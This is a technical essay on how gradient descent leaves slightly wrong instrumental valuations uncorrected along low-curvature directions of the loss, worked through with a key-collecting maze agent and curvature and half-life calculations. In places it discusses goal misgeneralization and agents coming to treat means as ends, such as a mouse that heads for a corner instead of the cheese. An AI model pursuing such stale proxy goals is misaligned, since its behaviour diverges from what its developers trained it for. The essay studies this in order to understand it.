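# Why training is slow to correct slightly wrong values where the loss is flat

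## Instrumental values that outlive their use

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, now usually a neural network, by scoring what it does. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and from time to time receives a number, the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds to what it observes) to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

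An agent that learns in this way comes to pursue the events that earn reward, and also whatever usually leads to them. Most of the time this is simply skill. But the training environment may change so that something that once led to reward no longer does. According to an argument that comes partly from economics, further training often removes the agent's attraction to it slowly, and sometimes never completely, because a slightly wrong valuation reduces reward so little that there is almost no pressure to correct it.

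Saying that an agent values keys means only that something in its parameters makes it more likely to act in ways that get it keys. Words like "value" and "pursue" need not imply feelings here.

### Means and ends

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having only because it helps to obtain something else, and terminal value if an agent values it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Both motives lead to the same choice as long as vegetables are the healthier option. If Alice were offered an equally healthy ice cream, she would have no reason to keep eating vegetables if she ate them only for her health.

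Reinforcement learning has a technical version of this distinction. The reward of a state is what the agent earns in that state. Its value is, roughly, the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts well. Holding a key may earn no reward but still have a high value, because the agent can use the key to open a nearby chest that gives a reward.

Working out a key's value in this sense from scratch takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider the routes it might take, the chests it might reach and the other keys it might find on the way, and do so again at every step. Many agents instead learn an estimate once and reuse it. Chess players similarly count a queen as nine pawns without asking what it will accomplish in a particular game. In his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior*, Akerlof (2001) attributes such rules of thumb in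 people and firms to cognitive parsimony, meaning that decision-makers leave out factors that have only a small effect on profit or utility. This evidence is about humans and applies to neural networks only by analogy. Research on evolved reward functions, which Marklund and colleagues review, is a closer parallel. These functions often reward means as well as ends because doing so speeds up learning. Evolutionary biologists often give the same explanation for why desires for food and play seem hardwired, although they affect genetic fitness only indirectly.

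A stored estimate of something's value can go out of date. An agent that recalculated the value of a key at each step, from an accurate model of its world, would lower that value as soon as keys stopped being useful. An agent with a stored estimate keeps the old value until training changes it. A stale valuation is a learned valuation that was right when it was formed but no longer matches what the thing contributes to reward.

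Even a slight confusion of means with ends can be harmful, as Marklund and colleagues show with a world of three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and has to wait a long time before it can move to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to a terminal state, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns it to the common state. The right policy is to keep cycling through the three states. Now suppose that the reward function wrongly gives $M/20$ for being in the instrumental state. If a cycle takes a hundred steps, cycling yields roughly $M/100$ per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields $M/20$. The best policy under the faulty reward function is therefore to stay there forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world.

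The reward function in that example is wrong, so training pushes the agent towards the error. With a stale valuation, the error is in the agent, and the reward function may be perfectly correct. Training then pushes against the error, but we still need to determine how strongly.

### An agent that collects keys

Suppose an agent is in a maze that contains keys and locked chests. It earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up one key. At first it trains in mazes with few keys and many chests. Every key it picks up eventually opens a chest, so it learns to seek keys, and the value it gives them is correct.

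Then the mazes change so that there are many keys and few chests. The first few keys are as useful as before, but once the agent has enough for all the remaining chests, another key is worthless and fetching one wastes time. The right value of a key now depends on how many the agent already has, so the old valuation, which treats every key as good, is no longer correct.

What does the stale valuation cost? Not much. The agent still opens the chests. It takes some detours for surplus keys, and because reinforcement learning usually counts later reward for a little less than earlier reward, the delay costs it something. If the surplus keys happen to lie on the way to the chests, the cost is zero. (Had the keys been heavy, or had the maze set off an explosion at every key too many, the agent would lose a great deal of reward, and nobody would expect the habit to last.)

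A wrong valuation can also have little effect on the training loss because training rarely penalizes it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal because it leads to the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in most training mazes, but to very different behaviour in some new ones. Training can correct the wrong valuation only in distinguishing situations, where acting on it earns less reward than acting on the right one.

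Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such situations are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal. If the total reward in each maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one training maze in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, however badly it does in the distinguishing mazes. A training procedure that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore stop at this policy, which may then fail most of the time if most of the mazes the mouse later meets are distinguishing. The result shows only that this outcome is possible. Judging how likely it is requires looking at how training moves the parameters.

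### Loss, gradient and curvature

Training minimizes a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does. In reinforcement learning, one can think of the loss as the reward the agent fails to earn. If each setting of the parameters is a place in a landscape, the loss is the height of the ground there. The gradient is the slope at the network's current place, and it gives the direction in which the ground rises fastest and how fast it rises. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, and the size of each step is the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate.

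Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as one moves, or the second derivative in calculus. At the bottom of a valley, the slope is zero in every direction. A small step away from the bottom, the ground is already steep if curvature is high but still nearly level if it is low.

*Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a long, narrow valley with two parameters, where the loss is $0.1x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$. The curvature is 4 across the valley and 0.2 along its floor. If gradient descent starts at $(-5, -2)$ with a learning rate of 0.45, then after 30 steps the error across the valley has shrunk from 2 to about 0.0025. The error along the floor has shrunk only from 5 to about 0.3, because each step removes just 9% of what is left. A larger learning rate would speed up progress along the floor, but the steepness across the valley limits how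 large it can be. At 0.5, the steps across the valley overshoot so far that the error there never shrinks, and above 0.5 it grows.

A real network has millions or billions of parameters, so the loss can curve in a great many directions. The Hessian is the table of all the loss's second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature along it. A direction is flat if its curvature is zero or very small compared with the largest curvature. For a network with a billion parameters, the full table would have $10^{18}$ entries, and even partial information about it takes some effort to get. University of Toronto's *Taylor Approximations* (2021) notes that the main deep-learning software computes gradients automatically but makes second derivatives much more cumbersome. Most people who train a network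 never look at second derivatives.

A smooth curve is level at its lowest and highest points. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this fact in 1985 to explain how firms that are slow to change their prices could be nearly rational and still affect the whole economy. As Akerlof retells it, a firm's profit is flat near its best price, so a firm that keeps its old price after the money supply grows by some fraction loses an amount roughly proportional to the square of that fraction. For a change of 0.05, the square is 0.0025. Economists call such a loss second-order. But if many firms keep their old prices, total output changes in proportion to the 0.05 itself, so mistakes that lose each firm very little can together have a sizeable effect on the economy.

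### The argument in steps

A valuation's deviation is the difference between its present setting and the setting that minimizes the training loss. The corrective gradient is the part of the gradient that pushes this deviation back towards zero.

1. The agent holds a stale valuation.
2. Near the optimum the loss is quadratic in the deviation, so the corrective gradient equals the curvature times the deviation.
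3. Some valuations lie in directions of low curvature.
4. Training is finite and noisy.
5. Therefore some stale valuations survive training.

Step 1 is an assumption about what networks learn. The key collector might have learned from the start to value a key only while some chest still lacks one, and then the change of mazes would not make its values outdated. Training in the first kind of maze favors neither this rule nor the rule of valuing every key, because both earn the same reward there.

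Step 2, the second-order loss of Akerlof and Yellen, does not by itself make an error persist. Near the bottom, the loss is quadratic in steep directions as well as flat ones (both terms in the textbook valley are squares), and gradient descent removes errors quickly in steep directions. A manager who sees that a new price would add almost nothing to profit may sensibly leave the old one in place for years, but gradient descent follows any slope, however slight. Given unlimited steps and no noise, it would eventually correct every error in a direction with positive curvature, and an error would stay for good only where the curvature is exactly zero. Step 4 is therefore necessary to the argument.

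Step 2 also holds only near the optimum. An agent that stood still in the instrumental state forever, like the one in the three-state world, would lose nearly all the reward it could have earned, even if its valuation were only slightly wrong.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3. Flat directions certainly exist. Dive into Deep Learning reports that measurements on deep networks find many eigenvalues near zero and a few large ones. But this doesn't show that the valuation of keys, or any other valuation we might care about, lies along a flat direction. There is even some reason to expect that the important ones don't. If a valuation makes a large difference to reward in training, errors in it raise the loss sharply, so the curvature is high. The stale valuations that survive should mostly be ones that hardly matter in training. They may still matter a lot elsewhere, as the mouse's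 valuation of the corner does once the cheese has moved.

The conclusion in step 5 is modest, since it claims only that some stale valuations survive. One could accept it and shrug. What makes it a worry for people who study the safety of AI systems is a further claim:

6. What survives may come to work as a terminal value.

This does not follow from the first five steps. The same outdated valuation may lead one agent to pick up spare keys when they are nearby and another to leave a chest unopened in order to keep a key, but only the second agent treats keys as something like an end.

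## The corrective gradient equals curvature times deviation

The second step of the argument holds for any smooth loss, whatever the parameters happen to encode. Start with a single parameter $\theta$, and suppose that the training loss $L$ has its minimum at $\theta^*$. The deviation is $d = \theta - \theta^*$. Taylor's formula gives the loss near the minimum in terms of its derivatives there:

$$L(\theta^* + d) = L(\theta^*) + L'(\theta^*)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(\theta^*)\,d^2 + \dots$$

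The first term is the loss that remains even at the best setting. The second term is zero, because the ground is level at the bottom. The dots stand for terms in $d^3$ and higher powers, which are usually negligible when $d$ is small. Writing $\lambda$ for the curvature $L''(\theta^*)$, we are left with

$$\text{excess loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2, \qquad \text{corrective gradient} \approx \lambda d,$$

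where the second expression is just the derivative of the first.

Let $\theta$ be the value the key collector assigns to a surplus key. The correct value is 0, and the current value is 0.3. If the curvature is 2, this error adds 0.09 to the loss, and the gradient that corrects it is 0.6. If the curvature is 0.002, the same error adds 0.00009 to the loss, and the gradient is 0.0006.

A smaller error produces a smaller gradient, but it also needs less correction. The gradient per unit of error is always $\lambda$, so gradient descent removes the same fraction of a large error as of a small one, as long as the loss stays quadratic. A slightly wrong valuation therefore persists because the curvature is low, not because the error is small.

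### Many parameters

With many parameters, the deviation is a vector $d$ with one entry per parameter, and the excess loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The slope of the loss along one parameter generally depends on the deviations of the others too.

The Hessian's eigenvectors undo the mixing. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes on neural network training, rotates the coordinates until each axis lies along an eigenvector. The excess loss then splits into a sum of separate terms $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the deviation along eigenvector $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature there. The gradient along that eigenvector is $\lambda_i d_i$ and depends on no other deviation. Gradient descent follows the same path whether or not we rotate the axes, so we may treat a billion-parameter problem as a billion one-parameter problems. (This trick fails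 for optimizers that rescale each parameter's step separately, which a later section covers.)

A valuation can have components along several eigenvectors. Suppose the error of 0.3 in the value of a surplus key is the sum of two parts of 0.15, one along a steep direction and one along a flat direction. The steep part vanishes within a few steps and the error falls to 0.15, where it seems to stop. Anyone who watched only those first few steps would expect the error to reach zero soon.

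### Half-lives and the limit on the learning rate

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient. Along one eigenvector this gives

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\lambda d_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,d_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, d_0.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining deviation. The half-life is $\ln 2 / (-\ln(1-\eta\lambda))$ steps, or about $0.693/(\eta\lambda)$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small.

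The same formula explains why the learning rate had a limit in the valley described earlier. When $\eta\lambda$ is between 1 and 2, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is negative, so each step overshoots the minimum but still lands closer to it than before. When $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the valley, the largest curvature was 4, so the limit was 0.5.

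How quickly training corrects an error in a flat direction therefore depends on how flat that direction is compared with the steepest one. In the table below, the learning rate is 1 divided by the largest curvature, so a single step removes any error in the steepest direction.

| Times flatter than the steepest direction | Half-life in steps | Share of the deviation left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
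| 10 | about 7 | practically none |
| 1,000 | about 693 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | 99% |

Raising the learning rate to the stability limit would halve the long half-lives, but the last one would still be about 347,000 steps. Almost all of an error with that half-life would remain after most training runs, even though the gradient points in the right direction throughout.

### What a finite schedule leaves behind

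In practice the learning rate seldom stays constant. Most training procedures lower it towards the end, mainly to average out the noise that comes from estimating the gradient on a sample of the data. If the learning rate at step $k$ is $\eta_k$, the share of the deviation that survives is the product of all the factors $(1-\eta_k\lambda)$. For a flat direction each $\eta_k\lambda$ is tiny, and $1-x$ is then very close to $e^{-x}$, so

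$$\frac{d_T}{d_0} \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \eta_k\Big).$$

Only the sum of the learning rates matters here, not their order. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) calls this sum intrinsic time. In its model of training, a lower learning rate adds less new noise but also slows intrinsic time, so learning slows and old noise decays more slowly.

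The learning rate schedule can noticeably change how much of a deviation remains at the end of a run. In a direction where a constant learning rate would leave 37%, a cosine schedule that starts at the same rate leaves 61%, because the rate falls to zero along half a cosine wave, which halves the sum of the learning rates over the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule leaves 41% if its warmup is negligible and it holds the same peak rate for 80% of the steps before lowering it linearly to zero.

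The learning rates in any finite schedule have a finite sum, so some deviation remains in every direction of low curvature. With some schedules, this would be true even if training never ended. If the learning rate falls by 0.1% at each step, its values add up to a thousand times the initial rate, and a direction with $\eta_0\lambda = 0.001$ keeps 37% of its deviation forever. If the rate falls more slowly, for example in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, the sum grows without limit. In the noiseless case, such a schedule would eventually remove the deviation in every direction of positive curvature, but only after more steps than anyone trains for.

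### What a surviving error can cost

Errors that survive because of low curvature are cheap in training. We can say exactly how cheap. After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, the excess loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d_0^2 (1-\eta\lambda)^{2T}$. If $\eta\lambda$ is at most 1, this is no more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d_0^2\, e^{-2\eta\lambda T} = \frac{d_0^2}{4\eta T}\; a e^{-a}, \qquad\text{where } a = 2\eta\lambda T.$$

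The function $ae^{-a}$ peaks at $a = 1$, where it equals $1/e$. Whatever the curvature, then,

$$\text{excess loss after } T \text{ steps} \le \frac{d_0^2}{4e\,\eta T}.$$

Bach (2025) obtains the bound this way in the textbook chapter *Optimization for Machine Learning*. It works because errors in steep directions raise the loss a lot but disappear quickly, while errors in flat directions persist but raise it only a little. The remaining errors that add most to the loss are in directions between these extremes, where the curvature $\lambda$ is about $1/(2\eta T)$.

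In a run of 10,000 steps, with the learning rate and the largest curvature both equal to 1 and an initial deviation of 1 in every direction, the bound on the loss added by any one direction's remaining deviation is about 0.0000092. A direction 20,000 times flatter than the steepest reaches this bound, with 61% of its deviation remaining. A direction a million times flatter than the steepest keeps 99% of its deviation but adds only about 0.0000005 to the loss.

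The bound also holds for all directions together if we replace $d_0^2$ by the sum of the squared initial deviations. So even many surviving errors cannot add up to a large training loss unless the agent started far from the minimum. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound, but not necessarily the errors. In the flattest directions the extra steps change almost nothing, because the errors there added less to the loss than the bound from the start.

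A run's loss curve is a poor guide to how far the parameters still have to move. Each direction's contribution to the loss decays exponentially, but the steep directions decay fastest, so the flattest ones eventually account for most of the remaining loss. Bach compares two problems with a thousand parameters each. In the first, the curvatures fall off as $1, 1/2, 1/3, \ldots$, and the loss eventually declines exponentially. In the second, they fall off as $1, 1/4, 1/9, \ldots$, and the loss declines only as a power of the number of steps, because there is always a flatter direction that has barely begun to move. Judging by the loss curve, the second run looks as if it has nearly converged.

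### When the curvature is exactly zero

If $\lambda = 0$ and the loss is exactly level along the direction, the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ is 1 and the deviation never changes. Gradient descent then settles at the minimum nearest to its starting point, as Grosse shows for quadratic losses. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, express the same thing through the matrix $\exp(-Ht)$, which turns the initial parameters into the trained ones when steps are infinitely small. An eigenvalue of zero becomes $e^0 = 1$, and the starting value passes through training unchanged. (They also measured how much of a small trained network behaves like this, a result for a later section.)

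If the loss is flat along a whole line, every point on the line minimizes it, so by the training loss, a surplus key valued at 0.3 is no more wrong than one valued at 0. We can call the 0.3 a deviation, or call the valuation stale, only by a standard from outside training, such as how well the agent would do in mazes it has not seen.

Zero curvature at the minimum does not always mean that the ground is level, though. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, start from the loss $x^4/4$. It has a single minimum at 0 and no curvature there. Its gradient is $x^3$, so a step of gradient descent gives

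$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta x_t^2)\,x_t.$$

The fraction removed at each step now depends on the size of the error and dwindles along with it. To find the rate, look at $1/x^2$. When $\eta x_t^2$ is small, one step adds about $2\eta$ to it, so

$$x_t \approx \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{1 + 2\eta x_0^2\, t}},$$

which for large $t$ shrinks like one over the square root of time. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $x_0 = 1$, the first halving takes about 15 steps, the second about 60 and the third about 240. Getting down to 1% takes about 50,000 steps. No fixed half-life exists. In contrast to the quadratic case, a small error really is slower to correct than a large one, even in relative terms.

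Surplus parameters can make the loss this flat. Davis and colleagues give the example of matrix factorization, which means writing a matrix as a product of smaller ones. If the smaller matrices have more columns than the task requires, the loss grows only like the fourth power of the distance from the solutions, which slows gradient descent. As a toy version, suppose the key collector computes the value of a surplus key as a product $ab$ of two weights, the right value is 0, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab)^2$. If both weights start at the same positive number $x$, each has the gradient $x^3$, as above. The weights then shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and their product, the key's computed value, shrinks like $1/t$. If the weights start out unequal, the larger one does not shrink toward zero, and the remaining curvature makes the decay exponential again.

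A loss can be steep in one direction and quartic in another. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2026), in *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent*, study the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(v+u^4)^2 + u^4$, whose curvatures at the minimum are 1 along $v$ and 0 along $u$. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate quickly reaches the curved floor of the valley, then makes very slow progress along it. In their runs it stalled orders of magnitude short of the target distance of $10^{-6}$. A method that adds an occasional long step, with step size equal to the loss divided by the squared gradient norm, reached the target in 66 steps. For $x^4/4$, this rule multiplies the error by exactly ¾ each time. The slowness therefore depends on both the loss and the optimizer.

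### Small loss, small gradient, small curvature, small deviation

People conflate these four when they talk casually about training, for example by saying that a model "has converged" because its loss has stopped falling. They are easy to distinguish with numbers.

| Direction | Curvature | Deviation | Gradient | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, small error | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Flat, moderate error | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
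| Flat, enormous error | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

The first two errors add the same amount to the loss, but the second is a thousand times larger and its gradient is a thousand times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step removes the first error completely, while the second takes about 693,000 steps to halve. An excess loss of $\epsilon$ allows a deviation of up to $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$, so a low loss tightly limits deviations only where the curvature $\lambda$ is high.

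The third error lies in the same flat direction as the first and has as large a gradient. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) likewise uses "flat" for low curvature without implying that the gradient vanishes. A straight ramp has zero curvature everywhere, but gradient descent moves down it at a constant speed, and a valuation on such a ramp would change quickly. A stale valuation stays in place because the gradient is small relative to the error, and the derivation gets this from low curvature only near a minimum.

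### Where the approximation fails

The first failure comes from the higher-order terms omitted from the Taylor expansion. It affects flat directions most, because the quadratic term has to outweigh the higher ones and in a flat direction it is small. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}d^4$ with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The gradient is $\lambda d + d^3$, and the cubic term is the larger one for any deviation above 0.01. At a deviation of 0.3 it is 900 times larger, so the correction is about 900 times faster than the curvature at the minimum alone would give. Training would reduce this error quickly to around 0.01 and only then stall. In other losses the higher-order terms can weaken the gradient instead. Low curvature at the minimum therefore shows that a small stale valuation will persist, but not that a *large* one will.

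Second, training may be near a level point that isn't a minimum, such as a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In the downward directions, $\lambda$ is negative and the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1, so each step increases the distance from the saddle instead of correcting it. *A survey of deep learning optimizers* (Kashyap, 2023) describes saddle points surrounded by plateaus where the loss is high but the curvature is small. On such a plateau, an agent can perform badly and still improve slowly, and the bound on how much a surviving error can increase the loss does not apply.

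Third, $\lambda$ may change during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the largest curvature. In one network, trained with steps too small for the learning rate to limit the curvature, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With ordinary learning rates, it rose to 2 divided by the learning rate and hovered there, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but kept falling over longer periods. On a fixed quadratic bowl, gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds this value. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the largest curvature rose again until it reached the new limit.

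This contradicts the picture in which someone measures the steepest curvature and then chooses a safe learning rate, but the half-life estimates still roughly hold. If the product of learning rate and largest curvature ends up near 2, a direction a million times flatter than the steepest still has a half-life of about 347,000 steps. The largest curvature alone doesn't show whether flat directions stay as flat relative to the steepest one as it sharpens. Cohen and colleagues also note that when training uses random batches of data, as it usually does, the largest curvature does not level off at any particular value.

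Curvature can also fall during training. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing among options, can always lower its loss a little more by becoming more confident, so it may have no minimum to expand around. Gur-Ari and colleagues solve a small example with two classes. Most directions in it are exactly flat, so training leaves the parameters' starting values along them unchanged. In the others, the curvature at step $t$ is about $1/(\eta t)$. With this curvature, the formula for the surviving share gives a slow decay even in the steepest directions. Each halving of a perturbation takes as many steps as all the training before it, so half of a perturbation present at step 1,000 is left at step 2,000, and a quarter at step 4,000.

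Parameters may move even along a direction of exactly zero curvature. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) analyses networks whose minima form a surface, trained with learning rates close to the stability limit. The parameters oscillate along the direction of largest curvature, and as they do, they drift along the surface towards places where that curvature is lower. In the remaining directions, errors still shrink by a factor of roughly $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. The drift can therefore change a valuation that lies along the surface, even though the loss there is flat. But it depends on the largest curvature, not on whether surplus keys are worth anything, so it could make a stale valuation worse as easily as better.

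## What makes a valuation lie in a flat direction

So far the value of a surplus key has been a single number that gradient descent adjusts directly. In a real network, a valuation is produced by many weights, the numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. A wrong weight lowers reward only through its effect on the valuation, which influences the agent's actions, which determine the reward. Whether a valuation lies in a flat direction depends on how strongly each of these steps passes on an error.

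### From weights to loss

Take a single weight $\theta$ that produces a valuation $w(\theta)$, and let $\ell(w)$ be the loss that results from acting on that valuation. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \ell'(w)\,w'(\theta), \qquad \frac{d^2L}{d\theta^2} = \ell''(w)\,w'(\theta)^2 + \ell'(w)\,w''(\theta).$$

At the minimum $\ell'(w)$ is zero, so only the first term of the second derivative remains. The curvature along the weight is therefore the squared sensitivity of the valuation to that weight, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the valuation. The sensitivity is squared because it scales both the weight's error on the way to the valuation and the gradient on the way back. By the same rule, $\ell''(w)$ is the squared sensitivity of the choice to the valuation, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the choice.

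In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) derive the version for many parameters and point out that it does not need a one-to-one mapping, so a million weights may determine one valuation. If $g$ is the vector of the valuation's sensitivities to all the weights, the Hessian is $\ell''(w)\,gg^\top$. The loss then curves only along $g$, and its curvature there is $\ell''(w)$ times the sum of the squared sensitivities. Training therefore corrects a valuation with a sensitivity of 0.1 to each of a hundred weights as fast as one with a sensitivity of 1 to a single weight.

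When a network learns from many examples, the second term may not vanish. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, writes out the same two terms for each example separately. The slopes of the individual examples can cancel in the average without being zero themselves, and then part of the second term remains. It disappears if the network fits every example exactly. For such a network under squared loss, Miyagawa (2026) proves in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* that the curvatures along directions that can change the network's outputs add up to the average squared sensitivity of those outputs. The squared-sensitivity rule is an approximation for a network that fits its data imperfectly.

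### The key collector in numbers

Suppose the agent spends effort $x$ on surplus keys. They are truly worth $v$ per unit of effort, and the effort costs $kx^2/2$, since the agent fetches the nearest keys first and then has to go farther. The agent acts on a stored worth $w$, so it picks the effort that maximizes $wx - kx^2/2$, which is $x = w/k$. This earns it $vw/k - w^2/(2k)$. The best it could have earned, with $x = v/k$, is $v^2/(2k)$. The difference is $(w-v)^2/(2k)$, and if surplus keys occur in a share $\alpha$ of training situations, the average loss is

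$$L = \frac{\alpha\,(w-v)^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{with gradient } \frac{\alpha\,(w-v)}{k} \text{ and curvature } \frac{\alpha}{k}.$$

In the earlier example, surplus keys were worthless. For a slight error, suppose instead that nine in ten of them open a chest the agent had not yet found, so that $v = 0.9$ while the agent still uses $w = 1$. Suppose also that $k = 1$, that one maze in a hundred contains surplus keys ($\alpha = 0.01$), and that the learning rate is 0.1. In a maze with surplus keys, the agent earns 0.4 instead of 0.405. The gradient is 0.001, and each step removes a thousandth of the error, so the half-life is 693 steps. If every maze contained surplus keys ($\alpha = 1$), the half-life would be under 7 steps.

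A half-life of 693 steps is short compared with most training runs. For rarity alone to make half of the error survive 100,000 steps, surplus keys would have to occur in only about one maze in 14,000.

The model also assumes that the agent stores a separate worth for surplus keys. If it used one number for all keys, and keys in the other ninety-nine mazes were truly worth 1, the loss would be lowest at the average, $w = 0.999$. Training would quickly reach that average, leaving surplus keys overvalued by 0.099, and more training would not help because the agent could not value the two kinds of key differently. A real network is probably somewhere in between. If it computes the worth of a surplus key as $s + c$, where $s$ applies to every key and $c$ only to surplus ones, the two curvatures are about 1 and 0.0099, and the slower half-life is about 700 steps, nearly the same as in the simple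 model.

### Four sources of flatness

Two more quantities complete the chain. Let $S$ be the stakes, a factor that multiplies both the worth of keys and the cost of effort, and let the valuation depend on a single weight through $w = g\theta$. The curvature along that weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha\,S\,g^2}{k}.$$

The table starts with all four quantities equal to 1, then changes them one at a time by a factor of ten. The learning rate stays at 0.1.

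| Source of flatness | Change | Curvature | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 | about 7 |
| The situation is rare | $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.1 | about 69 |
| The stakes are low | $S = 0.1$ | 0.1 | about 69 |
| The choice barely responds to the valuation | $k = 10$ | 0.1 | about 69 |
| The weight barely moves the valuation | $g = 0.1$ | 0.01 | about 693 |
| All four together | all of the above | 0.00001 | about 693,000 |

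The last row is the most worrying for anyone who hopes that training will correct stale valuations. The factors multiply, so a valuation can lie in a very flat direction without being extreme on any one factor.

A valuation can lie in a flat direction because the situations it affects are rare. In a maze with surplus keys, the loss is still steeply curved, but it becomes flat when averaged with all the mazes in which the valuation plays no part. Earlier research had linked memorized training examples to high curvature. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a pattern similar to the one in the mazes in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They propose that each memorized passage curves the loss in its own direction, so that averaged over the data these directions are flatter than the ones many passages share. At one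 layer, the flatter half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

The result from Merullo and colleagues makes it more plausible that things a large network rarely uses end up in flat directions, though they studied memorized passages rather than valuations and had to approximate the curvature. When they removed the flattest directions from the model, it recited much less memorized text, as they intended, and its logical reasoning held up. But it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, so flat directions in this model evidently contribute to some of its abilities.

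Rarity can also make it hard for training to tell two valuations apart. Suppose the mouse from the earlier mazes gives a worth $a$ to cheese and $b$ to the top-left corner, and adds them up when the cheese is in the corner. In those mazes only the sum $a + b$ matters, and worth can shift from the cheese to the corner without any effect on behaviour. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list this kind of linear dependence between a network's internal signals as one of three structures that leave parameters free to vary. If the cheese lies elsewhere in a share $\alpha$ of mazes, and the mouse follows the same effort rule as the key collector with $k = 1$, the loss is

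$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)(a+b-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\big[(a-1)^2 + b^2\big].$$

The loss has curvature $2 - \alpha$ in the direction that changes the sum of the cheese and corner values, but only $\alpha$ in the direction that shifts value between them. With $\alpha = 0.01$, training corrects the total value of the cheesy corner about 200 times faster than it corrects how that value is divided between the cheese and the corner.

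A valuation can lie in a flat direction because its **stakes are low** compared with those of whatever else the agent is learning. Dividing every reward in the environment by ten would change little, since one could then raise the learning rate tenfold. But suppose the mazes also contain lava, and a valuation of lava has a curvature of 100. Gradient descent is then stable only for learning rates below 0.02. If surplus keys appear in one maze in a hundred, lowering the rate to 0.01 to keep training stable raises the half-life of the key collector's error from 693 steps to about 6,900.

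**Unresponsive choices.** The cost parameter $k$ has two opposite effects on how curved the loss is in the valuation. With $k = 10$, misspent effort is penalized more, which makes the loss ten times more curved in the effort. But the effort responds only a tenth as much to the valuation, and the square of this response reduces the curvature a hundredfold, so the net reduction is tenfold. If something other than cost made the response ten times weaker, such as a rule limiting how fast the agent may change course, the curvature would fall a hundredfold.

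The sensitivity $g$ can depend on other weights. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) analyzes a small network whose output depends on the product of three weights, $w_1w_2w_3$. The curvature along $w_1$ is proportional to $(w_2w_3)^2$, so it is ten thousand times smaller when the other two weights are both 0.1 than when both are 1. Each additional layer adds another factor to the product.

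Of these four sources, only insensitive weights can preserve an error that loses a lot of reward. If $g = 0.01$ and the other three quantities are 1, an error of 0.1 in the valuation loses as much reward as before in every maze, but its half-life is about 69,000 steps because the weight has to move by 10 to correct it. This is consistent with the earlier bound on how much reward a surviving error can lose, since that bound grows with the square of the distance the weight has to move.

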